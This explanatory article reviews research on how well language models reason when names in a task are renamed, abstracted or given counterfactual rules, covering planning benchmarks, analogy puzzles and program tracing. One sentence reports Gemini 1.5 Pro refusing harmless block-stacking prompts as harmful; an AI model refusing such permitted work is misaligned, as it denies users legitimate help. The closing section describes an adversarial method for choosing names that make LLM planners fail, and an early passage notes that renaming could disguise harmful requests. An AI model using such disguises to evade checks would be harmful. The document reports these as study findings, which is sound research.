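# Does AI reasoning survive when names are changed or removed?

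## What does it mean to rename or abstract a task?

Renaming tests measure how far a language model's success at a task depends on the words used to describe it. Researchers replace the names of the things in a problem, leave the rest unchanged, and compare the model's scores before and after. They do this because language models learn from human-written text, where names carry a lot of information. A model that plans a delivery correctly may have followed the stated rules, or it may have relied on what usually goes with words like "truck" and "parcel". The difference also matters for misuse, because someone might disguise a harmful request by renaming its parts. Their uplift (how much more they could accomplish with the model than with other available means) would then depend on how well the model handles the renamed version.

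A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token of a text from the tokens before it. A token can be a whole word, a fragment of a word or a single character, and the model receives it as one unit, not as separate letters. *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "Strawberry", which may split into "Straw" and "berry". Names in code split less neatly. According to *TokDrift* (2025), Meta's Llama-3 splits the variable name `_sortedLst` into `_sorted`, `L` and `st`, but splits a respelling of the same name into `_sorted` and `_lst`. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working at length before it answers, which gives it room to keep track of unfamiliar names.

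### The condition that renaming tests

In logic and programming, many names are only labels. A function that takes x and returns x + 1 is the same as one that takes y and returns y + 1, and logicians call two expressions that differ only in this way alpha-equivalent. In *Names Don't Matter*, Işık and Li (2026) define this idea precisely by dividing a vocabulary into interchangeable names, such as variables, and words or symbols with a fixed meaning, such as "and" or "+". A renaming replaces each interchangeable name everywhere it appears, never gives two names the same replacement, and leaves the fixed words and symbols unchanged. Many papers call such renaming obfuscation.

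Let x be a task and f(x) the answer that a solver f returns. If f uses only the structure of the task, then

f(p(x)) = p(f(x))

The condition means that renaming a task and then solving it gives the same result as solving the task and then renaming the answer. Işık and Li designed a network that provably meets this condition. Standard language models have no such guarantee because they learn a separate representation for every token. Conventional planning programs search through possible actions and use names only to tell things apart. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) note in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* that these programs solve exactly the same tasks after a renaming.

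The equation is too strict for tasks with several right answers. If two roads lead to London, a solver may take one under the old names and the other under the new names without error. Corrêa and colleagues therefore accept every plan that passes a checking program. Işık and Li also measure consistency, with a score called alpha-covariance. They give a model n renamed versions of one task, translate the answers back into the original names, count the distinct answers u, and compute 1 − (u − 1)/(n − 1). Ten versions with four distinct answers score 1 − 3/9, or about 0.67. A model that returns the same wrong answer ten times scores a perfect 1, so the score means little without a measure of accuracy.

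### One delivery under four sets of names

In a small planning task, adapted from an example that Corrêa and colleagues use, a truck and a parcel are in Paris, a road joins Paris to London, and the parcel has to get to London. The task description also states what each action requires and changes. For example, loading requires the truck and the parcel to be in the same city, and it puts the parcel in the truck.

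| Part in the task | Original names | Neutral placeholders | Random strings | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | truck | item1 | zt9r | letter |
| Thing to deliver | parcel | item2 | mb2k | van |
| Starting point | Paris | item3 | h4wp | fuel |
| Destination | London | item4 | cq8d | driver |
| Puts the thing in the vehicle | load | action1 | vux3 | unload |
| Moves the vehicle | drive | action2 | kfe6 | park |
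| Takes the thing out | unload | action3 | rj5n | load |

A full renaming also changes the names of relations, such as "is in" and "is joined to". The correct plan has three steps in every version. With the original names, it is load(parcel, truck, Paris), drive(truck, Paris, London), unload(parcel, truck, London). With misleading names, which are real words with the wrong associations, it becomes unload(van, letter, fuel), park(letter, fuel, driver), load(van, letter, driver). This looks like nonsense but is correct, because this version defines "unload" as the action that puts the van inside the letter. The definitions contain everything needed to solve the task, but a solver that relies on the ordinary meaning of "unload" gets the first step wrong.

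A word must be replaced the same way everywhere it appears in the task. *LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of logical reasoning, gives an example of an inconsistent replacement. "My car has four wheels" implies "I own a car." If an experimenter changes "car" to "vehicle" in the premise but not in the conclusion, the conclusion no longer follows, and a model that changes its verdict is right to do so.

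### Alterations that test something else

Abstraction goes further than renaming by removing a task's domain content, so that only the relations between unnamed things remain. The delivery might become "an item and a carrier are at one point of a network, and the item must reach a neighbouring point." A search-and-replace command can rename a task, but abstracting it takes judgement, because somebody has to decide which facts matter. That person does part of the problem-solving before the model receives the task, and if they drop a fact that matters, the answer changes.

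A counterfactual task keeps the familiar words but changes the rules, so the correct answer changes too. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) asked models to add in base nine, where 5 + 5 is written 11. In the delivery example, a new rule might make "drive" name the destination first, so the middle step becomes drive(truck, London, Paris). A model can fail such a task simply because it missed the instruction, so Wu and colleagues added an easier question about each changed rule, such as which number comes next in base nine.

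Other edits change something other than names. Changing the numbers creates a new instance of the problem with its own answer. Adding an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of a truck, tests whether a model can ignore it. A logically equivalent rewrite changes the form of a statement but keeps its content, as when "all birds can fly" becomes "anything that cannot fly is not a bird".

Papers often group several of these changes together, and the results suggest they should not. Zhou and colleagues altered logic problems in four ways that should not affect the verdict, then measured how often six models changed their verdict anyway. The average rate was 33% after renaming, 25% after equivalent rewrites of a formula, 34% after rewordings of the conclusion (such as adding "or five times five equals one") and 16% after changes to the set of premises, such as reordering or repeating them. Their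 headline rate for each model pools all four. In their logic task, Wu and colleagues replace words so that true premises become false, for example by replacing "dogs" with "headphones", which combines renaming with a conflict with common sense.

### Measures of loss

Suppose a model's score is a on the original task and b on the altered one. The absolute drop is a − b, in percentage points. The relative drop is (a − b)/a. The retained share is b/a, or one minus the relative drop.

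If one model's score falls from 90 to 80 out of 100 and another's falls from 20 to 10, both lose 10 points. But the first retains 89% of its original score, while the second retains only 50%. The first model looks worse when errors are counted, because its errors double from 10 to 20, while the second's rise by only an eighth, from 80 to 90. The share retained is better for judging how much competence is left, and the error count is better for someone who has to rely on the answers.

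Guessing can make the retained share misleading. On questions with three possible answers, blind guessing earns about 33%. A model that falls from 90% to 45% retains half its score, but its margin over guessing shrinks from 57 points to 12, about a fifth of what it was. A reported drop can also be relative or absolute. Corrêa and colleagues report that one model lost 5.7% under renaming, which is a relative drop, from 245 solved tasks to 231. Out of all 360 tasks, the absolute drop is 3.9 percentage points.

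### Four causes of a drop

Some names carry information that a task needs but does not state. If the delivery description left out the road between Paris and London, a solver who knew some geography could fill the gap, but no solver could do so if the cities were called h4wp and cq8d. Better reasoning cannot recover the lost knowledge. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) treats this point formally, allowing only relabellings that preserve the relations on which the task depends. A model that continues "a b … a" with b can continue "u v … u" with v by the same mechanism, because the sequence contains everything it needs. When the prediction relies on memorised associations, a relabelling that breaks them produces a different task. For example, a question about a drug's side effects becomes a different task if the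 drug's name is replaced with a random string.

False associations do harm of another kind, because the new name suggests something untrue. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, had four models work out the state of a game after several moves, from rules in a formal language. Ordinary nouns such as "chair" and "forest" produced fewer fully correct answers than placeholders or random strings in all four. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, gave models short programs together with complete rules for running them. In one condition familiar operators exchanged meanings, so that "+" subtracted. In another, symbols from a rarely seen ancient script stood in for the operators. Nearly every model lost more from the exchanged operators, and one fell from 93% to 21%, against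 72% with the strange symbols. (Strictly, the exchange is a counterfactual task, since the program text stays as it was and its result changes.)

Even with neutral names, the solver has to remember what each label stands for at every step. Labels such as term1 and term2 are easy to confuse, which is how Świechowski and colleagues explain some of the performance losses with placeholders. Unfamiliar names may also split into more tokens. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that typing errors, which break words into rare fragments, hurt multi-step mathematics most, while filler words that only lengthened the prompt did little damage. *Say Anything but This* (2026) describes a similar problem with numbers, where an awkward split hides the digits' place value.

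Token splitting does not explain all of the harm, though. In the experiment by Thimmaiah and colleagues, exchanging the operators was more harmful than using the strange symbols, even though the exchange left the median human-written program at 81 tokens and the symbols raised it to 142.

The remaining cause is that renaming can make a memorised answer harder to recall. The task, or one much like it, may have appeared in the model's training text, and the original wording helps the model retrieve the solution. Researchers test for this by comparing tasks that a model has seen with tasks that it has not. *ALIAS* (2026) does so for specifications in TLA+, a formal language for describing how computer systems behave. Renaming lowered a Qwen model's score by 4.9 points on unseen tasks, where memory could not have helped. The drop on seen tasks was 3.3 points larger, with a confidence interval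 from −0.2 to 7.3, so it is unclear whether memory contributed. Some of the measured drop can also come from the grading rather than the model. In *ALIAS*, one estimate of the drop on unseen tasks was 4.2 points when the grading relied on names and 1.3 when it relied on what the specification did.

Random strings can introduce several of these causes at once, because they remove knowledge, weaken the link to memory and add bookkeeping. Experimenters can separate the causes by stating the necessary facts in the prompt, comparing neutral names with misleading ones, and writing new tasks.

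### Reading a drop, or the lack of one

A repeatable drop refutes the claim that the model uses only structure, but it does not show that the model cannot reason. People also slow down and make more mistakes when names are bad. *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (2026) reports that participants predicted the output of programs correctly 40.5% of the time, and that their accuracy fell by 1.8 points when the variables had new names and by 2.4 points when the names were adversarial. Wu and colleagues borrow a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what someone can do in principle, and performance, which is what they manage under test conditions. A model can likewise have a sound method but run out of tokens before it finishes applying it. Corrêa and colleagues saw Gemini 3.1 Pro, a reasoning model from Google, write out much longer reasoning on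 renamed tasks, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536 tokens.

If a model's score doesn't drop after renaming, that doesn't prove it is reasoning, either. A program that answers "unknown" to every question satisfies f(p(x)) = p(f(x)) without any reasoning. Wu and colleagues point out that a model that has memorised a puzzle about dogs could notice that "headphones" has replaced "dogs", reverse the change and recall the answer. A model can even recognise the original from its structure alone, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did when it identified Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, from a version in which every name was a random string.

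Equal averages can hide changes in both directions. If a model solves 80 of 100 tasks before renaming and 80 after, but only 65 both times, then renaming changed the outcome for 30 tasks, with 15 solved only before and 15 only after. Zhou and colleagues therefore also report the proportion of pairs in which a model gets both versions right.

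## What happens when the rules of a familiar task change?

Researchers had long tried to separate skill from memory by giving models new instances of a familiar task, such as sums unlikely to be in their training text. But that text covers much of the web, and outsiders rarely know what it contains, so they cannot be sure that an instance is new. In 2023, Wu and colleagues proposed changing the task instead. They describe a task as a function f_w(x), where x is the input and w is the set of conditions people normally take for granted, such as counting in base ten. A counterfactual task changes w, whereas an ordinary test changes only x. A model with a general method for addition should do about as well in base nine as in base ten, if the two are equally hard.

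### Eleven tasks with a changed rule

Addition was one of eleven tasks. Two others were running and writing programs in "ThonPy", an invented version of Python that numbers the items in a list from one instead of zero. The models also had to find the subject and verb in English sentences with a foreign word order, and to reason from premises that contradict common sense, where a believable conclusion can mislead them (a content effect). They placed objects on a map with its compass directions moved, wrote code to draw things upside down, found chords on retuned guitars and ukuleles, and named notes from well-known tunes in unusual keys. The last two tasks were judging chess openings after the knights and bishops had swapped places, and playing the card game SET with one rule inverted.

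A change to the rules can be small. Addition in base nine works the same way as in base ten, except that we carry at nine instead of ten. Take 47 + 36 in base nine, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and the left-hand digit counts nines. In the right-hand column, 7 + 6 makes thirteen, which is one nine and four left over, so we write 4 and carry 1. In the left-hand column, 4 + 3 + 1 makes 8. The answer is 84, whereas in base ten it would be 83.

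Wu and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude and Google's PaLM-2. GPT-4 was the strongest overall. The table shows some of its scores with a prompt to think step by step, and the last column shows its score on the easier question about the changed rule.

| Task | Changed rule | Score, usual rule | Score, changed rule | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base nine | 98% | 39% | 90% |
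| Predict a program's output | Lists start at one | 74% | 25% | 91% |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops trade places | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| Complete a SET of three cards | Exactly two cards must share a number | 100% | 61% | 96% |

These scores are out of date, since all four models are from 2023. They showed that GPT-4 could usually state the new rule and still fail to apply it. The chess result is worse than it looks because blind guessing earns 50%, so GPT-4's margin over guessing fell from 38 points to 4.

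Familiarity seems to explain much of the pattern. GPT-4 scored 60% in base eight and 74% in base sixteen, both common in computing, although base nine is closer to base ten. PaLM-2 placed objects more accurately when north and south were swapped (95%) than with the usual directions (84%). Wu and colleagues suggest that its training data included plotting software whose vertical axis points down.

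Some of the loss may come from the changed tasks being harder rather than from habit. Sums in base nine have slightly more digits on average, and base eleven needs an extra digit symbol. A musician who knows a tune in one key may have to recall it in that key and then transpose it, which adds a step. Some of the changed tasks may also have been less novel than they seem, because the web contains rotated drawings and unusual tunings. That would make the measured loss too small.

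The most informative result came from adding sixteen solved base-nine sums to the prompt, which raised GPT-4's score from 39% to 88%. Sixteen examples could hardly teach addition from nothing, so the model must already have had most of the method and failed to use it unprompted. Wu and colleagues put more weight on the remaining gap, since GPT-4 scored 99.9% in base ten with the same help. They also found that tasks and models with higher scores under the usual rules tended to score higher under the changed ones. They concluded that reasoning and reciting coexist in these models.

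### The dispute over shuffled alphabets

Experimenters can also change the order of the alphabet, and doing so led to a dispute over what a failure means. In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees one string turn into another, such as a b c d into a b c e, and has to change a new string, such as i j k l, in the same way. Most people answer i j k m. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave problems like this to GPT-3 and 57 undergraduates, and GPT-3 did better on average. It also beat 40 undergraduates on grids of digits with the same kinds of rules as Raven's matrices, a standard test of reasoning. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had an "emergent" ability to reason by analogy, meaning that it appeared without direct training on such problems. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in a paper with the same title, repeated the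 study with Mixtral-8x7B, a model with public weights, and confirmed the effects on the digit grids.

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, questioned what GPT-3's scores meant, because web pages discuss letter-string puzzles and GPT-3 could have learned from similar ones. They shuffled the alphabet into x y l k w b f z t n j r q a ..., printed it in the prompt, and made the changed letter move two places instead of one. In this alphabet x y l k becomes x y l b, because b comes two places after k, and t n j r becomes t n j a. GPT-3 solved fewer than 10% of the problems in four of the six types, while 121 undergraduates did about as well as they did with the ordinary alphabet. GPT-3 could still delete repeated letters and sort, which require only letters already in the string.

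Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, first reproduced GPT-3's original scores, then varied the alphabet more gradually. They reordered between two and twenty letters, or replaced the letters with symbols in a stated order. On the simplest problems, where letters moved by only one place, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets, compared with 49% for GPT-3 and 45% for GPT-4. People's scores stayed fairly level as the alphabet became stranger, but the models' scores dropped. GPT-4 could read the new alphabets. When asked directly, it named the next letter every time and the previous letter at least 97% of the time. The human advantage shrank on harder problems, where the new string also differed from the example in some way, such as running backwards. On these, people averaged 36% and GPT-4 27%.

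*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024) argued in reply that the models were failing at counting. To see that b comes two places after k, a solver has to locate both letters in an unfamiliar list, and language models were known to count badly. Webb, Holyoak and Lu therefore tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. On one problem, q a h v turned into q a h m. GPT-4 wrote code to look up the positions, found that the last letter had moved from position 15 to position 17, and correctly changed k w b f into k w b t. Nobody had told it to use code or that positions mattered. Using code greatly raised GPT-4's accuracy, to a level statistically indistinguishable from that of human participants.

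GPT-4 with code performed on par with people, getting 70 of 120 problems right. It failed all 20 that required replacing an out-of-place letter and 14 of the 20 that required sorting, but solved 64 of the other 80. Webb and colleagues note that 23 of its 50 errors followed a different but valid rule. For example, sorting x k l y w by the shuffled alphabet gives x y l k w, but so does swapping the second and fourth letters. People make such errors at a similar rate.

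Lewis and Mitchell agree with Webb and colleagues that GPT-4 did badly without code, but they reject the counting explanation. They argue that a solver needs to know only what "next" means in the order on the page, not that b is the sixth letter of the shuffled alphabet. In their view, applying "next" to any order is the abstraction that the puzzles should measure. Webb and colleagues see finding positions as a separate skill, and think that lacking it can hide the ability to draw analogies, much as poor eyesight can spoil a reading test.

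The counting explanation fits the two-place moves best. On ten problems that extended a sequence by a two-place step, GPT-4 got nine wrong after assuming a one-place step without checking it in code, and it solved the one where it did check. The explanation fits one-place moves less well, because GPT-4 could name the next letter almost perfectly and still failed many of the analogies. The comparison between GPT-4 with and without code is also flawed, because the prompt without code required an answer with no explanation, while the version with code could reason at length before answering. Some of the improvement may therefore come from writing out the steps. Testing GPT-4 with room to reason but no code would separate the effect of writing out the steps from the effect of using code.

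### Stated definitions against old habits

Two studies from 2025 included reasoning models and used tasks in which the prompt defines every symbol. In *Semantic Deception*, De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that replaced digits and arithmetic signs with words, then a sum written in those words. In one prompt "what" stood for 3, "is" for 4 and "France" for the plus sign, so that 34825 + 6071 appeared as "what is the capital of France, answer in one word". The correct response is 40896, but the wording suggests "Paris". We group this task with the changed rules because a practised response competes with the one the prompt defines, although strictly it is a renaming with misleading names.

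The study ran five sums ten times each and varied how much the replacement words meant when read together. When the words were nonsense strings, all four models scored at least 94%. When they formed a question with a one-word answer, OpenAI's GPT-4o fell to 40% and its reasoning model o1 to 94%, while DeepSeek's V3 fell to 88% and its reasoning model R1 to 40%. Few of the errors were answers to that question, such as "Paris". GPT-4o attempted the sum every time, so the wording interfered with its calculation even when it had recognised the task.

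De Leeuw and colleagues suggest that long written reasoning can hurt performance by repeating the misleading words. Their results give this little support, because o1 did far better than GPT-4o, and V3 also wrote out its reasoning. Five sentences per level is also a small sample, however many times each one is run. The published accuracies for GPT-4o and R1 are identical at every level except the first (90%, 82%, 60% and 40%), which is unlikely enough that the data should be rechecked.

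The programming study by Thimmaiah and colleagues, which compared swapping operators with replacing them with unfamiliar symbols, is larger and gives better evidence about reasoning models. They tested eleven models on programs in a simplified version of the language C, with its rules in the prompt. They swapped plus with minus, multiplication with division, "less than" with "greater than", and "and" with "or". All variables had random names, so the drops below are in addition to any effect of renamed identifiers. In a separate multiple-choice test, most models matched the formal rules to plain descriptions almost perfectly, so difficulty reading the notation is unlikely to explain their failures.

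The table shows how often five of the models correctly predicted a program's final state when the rules were written in the more detailed of two notations.

| Model and programs | Usual operators | Exchanged meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B, step by step | 77% | 2% | 48% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 7% | 86% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 63% | 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 79% | 99% |
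| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini, long generated programs | 55% | 17% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, long generated programs | 69% | 39% | 47% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro overrode the usual meanings almost perfectly on short programs, so the failure is not inherent to language models. The failure returned on machine-generated programs with a median length of 794 lines. On these programs, unfamiliar symbols hurt performance nearly as much as exchanged meanings did, which suggests that a large part of the problem was keeping track of so many new definitions. When models had to write out every step of a program's execution, Gemini scored only 32% with the usual operators and 35% with the exchanged ones. Exchanging the meanings did not lower its score, so the main obstacle in that task was length and detail.

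Writing out the steps does not reliably stop a model from applying an operator's usual meaning. Without step-by-step working, Llama scored 25% with the usual operators, 12% with unfamiliar symbols and 5% with exchanged meanings. Step-by-step working raised the first two scores to 77% and 48%, but the third fell to 2%. A model that reads "+" as addition can make the same mistake on every line of its working. The way the prompt states the rules can also change the score a great deal. On the same programs with exchanged meanings, QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, scored 7% when the rules were in the detailed notation and 71% when they were in the other notation.

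Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers and is a common way to produce reasoning models, does not guarantee that a model can handle changed rules either. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), the scores of two small models trained this way fell from 75% to 41% and from 64% to 36% when problems contained rules that contradicted what the models had learned. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better, as the progress from o3-mini to Gemini 2.5 Pro on short programs suggests.

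### Overriding a practised answer

Changing the rules tests whether a model can hold back a practised answer, which renaming with neutral names does not test. Recognising the original task helps a model with a renamed version, because the remembered answer is still right once the names are translated. In base nine, the same recognition produces 83 instead of the correct 84, and renaming digits cannot fix this because the 3 in the question still means three. A model that recalls the old answer more readily has to do more to avoid it.

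Lewis and Mitchell found a similar contrast in the digit grids. Replacing the digits with symbols barely changed GPT-4's score, which went from 81% to 79% on grids that don't rely on numerical order. Moving the blank square from its usual place in the bottom right corner cut the score to 48%, although GPT-4 could identify the blank's position. People scored 72% on the original grids and 77% with the blank moved.

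In the programming study, o3-mini lost 5 points when the operators looked unfamiliar and 37 when familiar operators were given different meanings. A low score on a counterfactual task is therefore poor evidence that a model cannot work with meaningless names.

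## Can models plan when every action and object has a meaningless name?

The strongest models can plan with meaningless names on most of the tasks they can solve at all. In a 2026 test, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 hard planning tasks with their original names and 231 when random strings replaced every name. Three years earlier, GPT-4 solved almost none of a much easier set after renaming. Planning tests give more direct evidence about meaningless names than tests that change the rules, because renaming changes only the labels in a correct plan, and a program can check the plan.

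### Why names make no difference to a planning program

A planning task consists of an initial state, a set of actions and a goal. A state is a list of the facts that hold at one moment, and any fact missing from the list is false. Each action has preconditions, which are the facts it requires, and effects, which are the facts it adds and deletes. If s is the current state, an action a is possible only when s contains every fact in pre(a), its preconditions. Performing it produces the new state

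s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)

where del(a) and add(a) are the facts that the action deletes and adds. A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if each action is possible when its turn comes and the final state contains the goal. Researchers usually write such tasks in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which has one file for the general rules (the domain) and another for the particular problem.

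At each step of its search, a conventional planning program (a classical planner) only has to check whether an action's preconditions match facts in the current state. Replacing "clear" with "province" in both places doesn't change any of the matches, so the search stays the same.

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) traces renamed planning tasks to 1998, when Drew McDermott put them into the International Planning Competition to check that the competing programs worked on any domain. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) applied the same check to language models. The benchmark began with two domains from the competition, Logistics and Blocksworld, and renamed versions of both. In Blocksworld, a hand moves blocks one at a time between a table and stacks.

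The version of Blocksworld with misleading names is called Mystery Blocksworld. The table shows one action in three versions. A block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it.

| | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | pick up x | attack x | 1jpkithdyjmlikck x |
| Preconditions | x is clear | province x | aqcjuuehivl8auwt x |
| | x is on the table | planet x | 51nbwlachmfartjn x |
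| | the hand is empty | harmony | 3covmuy4yrjthijd |
| Fact added | the hand holds x | pain x | gk5asm3f7u1fekpj x |
| Facts deleted | all three preconditions | all three preconditions | all three preconditions |

The other three actions are "succumb" for putting a block down, "overcome" for stacking it and "feast" for unstacking it. The relation "on" becomes "craves". Not every paper uses the name Mystery Blocksworld for this version. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) uses it for a version with neutral placeholders, where "on" becomes pred7 and "stack" becomes act3. Scores reported under the same name are therefore not always comparable.

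### Near-zero scores before 2024

Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 600 problems with three to five blocks, described in English. Without a worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 210 with the ordinary names, one with misleading names and none with random strings. With a worked example, it solved 26 with misleading names and 12 with random strings. The best result with misleading names was 54, or 9%, when the example also recorded the state before and after every action. GPT-3.5 solved none of the renamed problems described in English, and usually answered that the problem had no solution.

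One of GPT-4's errors suggests that it was following the form of the solved example in its prompt. In the problem, block a is on b, block d is on c, and the goal is to have c on a. The shortest plan is to take d off c, put d down, pick up c and stack it on a. In Mystery Blocksworld, those actions are "feast d from c, succumb d, attack c, overcome c from a". GPT-4 instead began by taking a off b, then tried to pick up c while d was still on it. The example's plan had the same form, but there removing one block was enough to free c.

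GPT-4 made the same error with the ordinary names when the prompt was in PDDL, so the failure was not entirely due to renaming. When the prompt described the same problem in English with ordinary names, GPT-4 took both stacks apart and found a valid plan that was two steps longer than necessary.

Feedback helped much less when the names were unfamiliar. Valmeekam and colleagues took 50 problems that GPT-4 had failed in each domain, checked its plans with a program called VAL, and returned the errors to GPT-4 for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 then solved 41 of the problems in ordinary Blocksworld and 35 in Logistics, but only 5 in Mystery Blocksworld. They concluded that whatever planning GPT-4 managed probably came from matching patterns rather than reasoning, because changing names should not affect reasoning.

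That was a reasonable reading for GPT-4, but the study has no human score for Mystery Blocksworld, so we cannot tell how much people's scores would also drop. On ordinary Blocksworld, 39 of 50 participants (78%) gave a valid plan for the one problem they each received.

Larger models did better with the ordinary names but hardly any better with the misleading ones. By 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, without an example in the prompt, solved 63% of the ordinary problems but less than 1% of the same problems in Mystery Blocksworld. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the Mystery Blocksworld prompts, with a message that a response would be harmful, although the task was still to stack blocks.

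### The first reasoning models

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested it on the same 600 problems within about a week (*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, 2024).

| Model | Ordinary names | Misleading names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63% | 0.8% | not reported |
| o1-mini | 57% | 19% | 3.5% |
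| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |

o1-preview retained 54% of its score with misleading names and 38% with random strings. Llama and the smaller o1-mini had similar scores on the ordinary problems, but o1-mini solved 115 Mystery Blocksworld problems and Llama solved five. Skill with familiar names was evidently a poor guide to skill without them, and training a model to reason at length seems to have made much of the difference.

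The prompts with random strings were also written in PDDL instead of English, and earlier models usually did worse in PDDL even with ordinary names. The change in format may account for some of the fall from 52.8% to 37.3%, so the table does not show that random strings are harder than misleading words.

In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in Logistics, where o1-preview solved 94% of 200 problems with ordinary names and 52% when random strings replaced them. It did even worse on long Blocksworld problems with ordinary names, solving 24% of the 110 that needed at least 20 steps. It also missed most impossible problems, rejecting 27 of 100 with ordinary names and 16 of 100 with random strings. With random strings, it wrongly called 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible.

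o1-preview took an average of 40 seconds on an ordinary problem and 111 seconds on one with random strings, and cost about $42 per 100 problems. The classical planner Fast Downward solved all 600 problems in every version, averaging well under a second each, at almost no cost.

### Harder tasks and stronger models

PlanBench's problems had become too small to measure the best models' progress. Its Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, whereas Corrêa and colleagues used problems with up to 477 blocks and some plans of more than 1,000 steps. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that models could not have seen the tasks in training.

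Besides Blocksworld, the domains involve making sandwiches for children with allergies (Childsnack), painting floor tiles (Floortile), running a lift (Miconic), coordinating planetary rovers (Rovers), pushing boxes (Sokoban), collecting spanners to tighten nuts (Spanner) and delivering packages (Transport). In the renamed version, random strings replace the names of all actions, relations and objects.

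Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt at each task and no tools, so it could not write a search program or call a planner. VAL checked every plan. Three classical planners, LAMA, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, attempted the same tasks with 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. LAMA is a common baseline, and the other two each won a track of the 2023 competition.

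| Solver | Original names | Random strings | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 94% |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 87% |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 74% |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 0% |

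Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more tasks than the best planner when the original names were kept, and three fewer when they were replaced with random strings. Gaps this small could easily change with another set of tasks or a second attempt. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 31 Spanner tasks before renaming and 41 after, although renaming removes information and shouldn't make a task easier. The comparison also depends on the resources allowed. Corrêa and colleagues point out that the planners ran on a single processor core and often finished in seconds, while the language models need large clusters of specialised chips.

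The differences between models are much larger. GPT-3.5 solved nothing in either version, GPT-4.1 solved a few tasks but only with the original names, and GPT-5 solved 152 with random strings. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5 probably did better because it was trained for reasoning. However, stronger models don't always keep a larger share of their score after renaming. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 solved nearly the same number of tasks with the original names, but after renaming R1 solved 64 fewer and Gemini 19 fewer. GPT-5 was stronger than both, yet it kept a smaller share of its score than Gemini. How a model was built or trained affects how much it relies on names, but we can't tell from the scores alone which aspect is responsible.

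The effect of meaningless names also depends on the domain, so a single average for DeepSeek-R1 would be misleading. R1 went from 38 solved tasks to 34 in Spanner and from 33 to 28 in Childsnack, where plans repeat the same few actions. It dropped much further in Blocksworld, from 19 to 3, and in Sokoban, from 10 to 0.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 14 fewer tasks overall after the renaming. It lost 18 across seven domains, including seven in Floortile, and gained four in Transport. These results come close to refuting the older view that language models cannot plan without familiar words, although Gemini wrote much longer reasoning on the renamed tasks and identified the original domain in four of the eight.

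### Names chosen to make models fail

Random strings test planning with names that carry no information, but some names could be much worse than random. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, searched for such names by training a small language model with reinforcement learning to propose them. The small model earned a reward whenever DeepSeek-V3.2 failed to plan with the proposed names, and a smaller reward for choosing names far in meaning from the originals. After each round, a second model could read DeepSeek's reasoning and suggest which kinds of names were causing trouble. A solver confirmed that every renamed task still had a solution.

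The study used three easy tasks so that failures would come from the names and not from the planning. In Go To Object, an agent on a grid has to reach a particular object. In Unlock, it has to fetch a key and open a door. The third task was a small version of Blocksworld. All the prompts were in English.

The table shows how DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini performed with the original names, random English words and the optimised names. In the last three columns, a checking program reported errors in the plan and the model could revise it, with up to three attempts in total.

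| Task and model | Original | Random words | Optimised | Original, with feedback | Random words, with feedback | Optimised, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock, R1 | 83% | 73% | 14% | 85% | 75% | 27% |
| Unlock, o4-mini | 93% | 57% | 16% | 100% | 85% | 32% |
| Go To Object, R1 | 97% | 94% | 29% | 100% | 97% | 74% |
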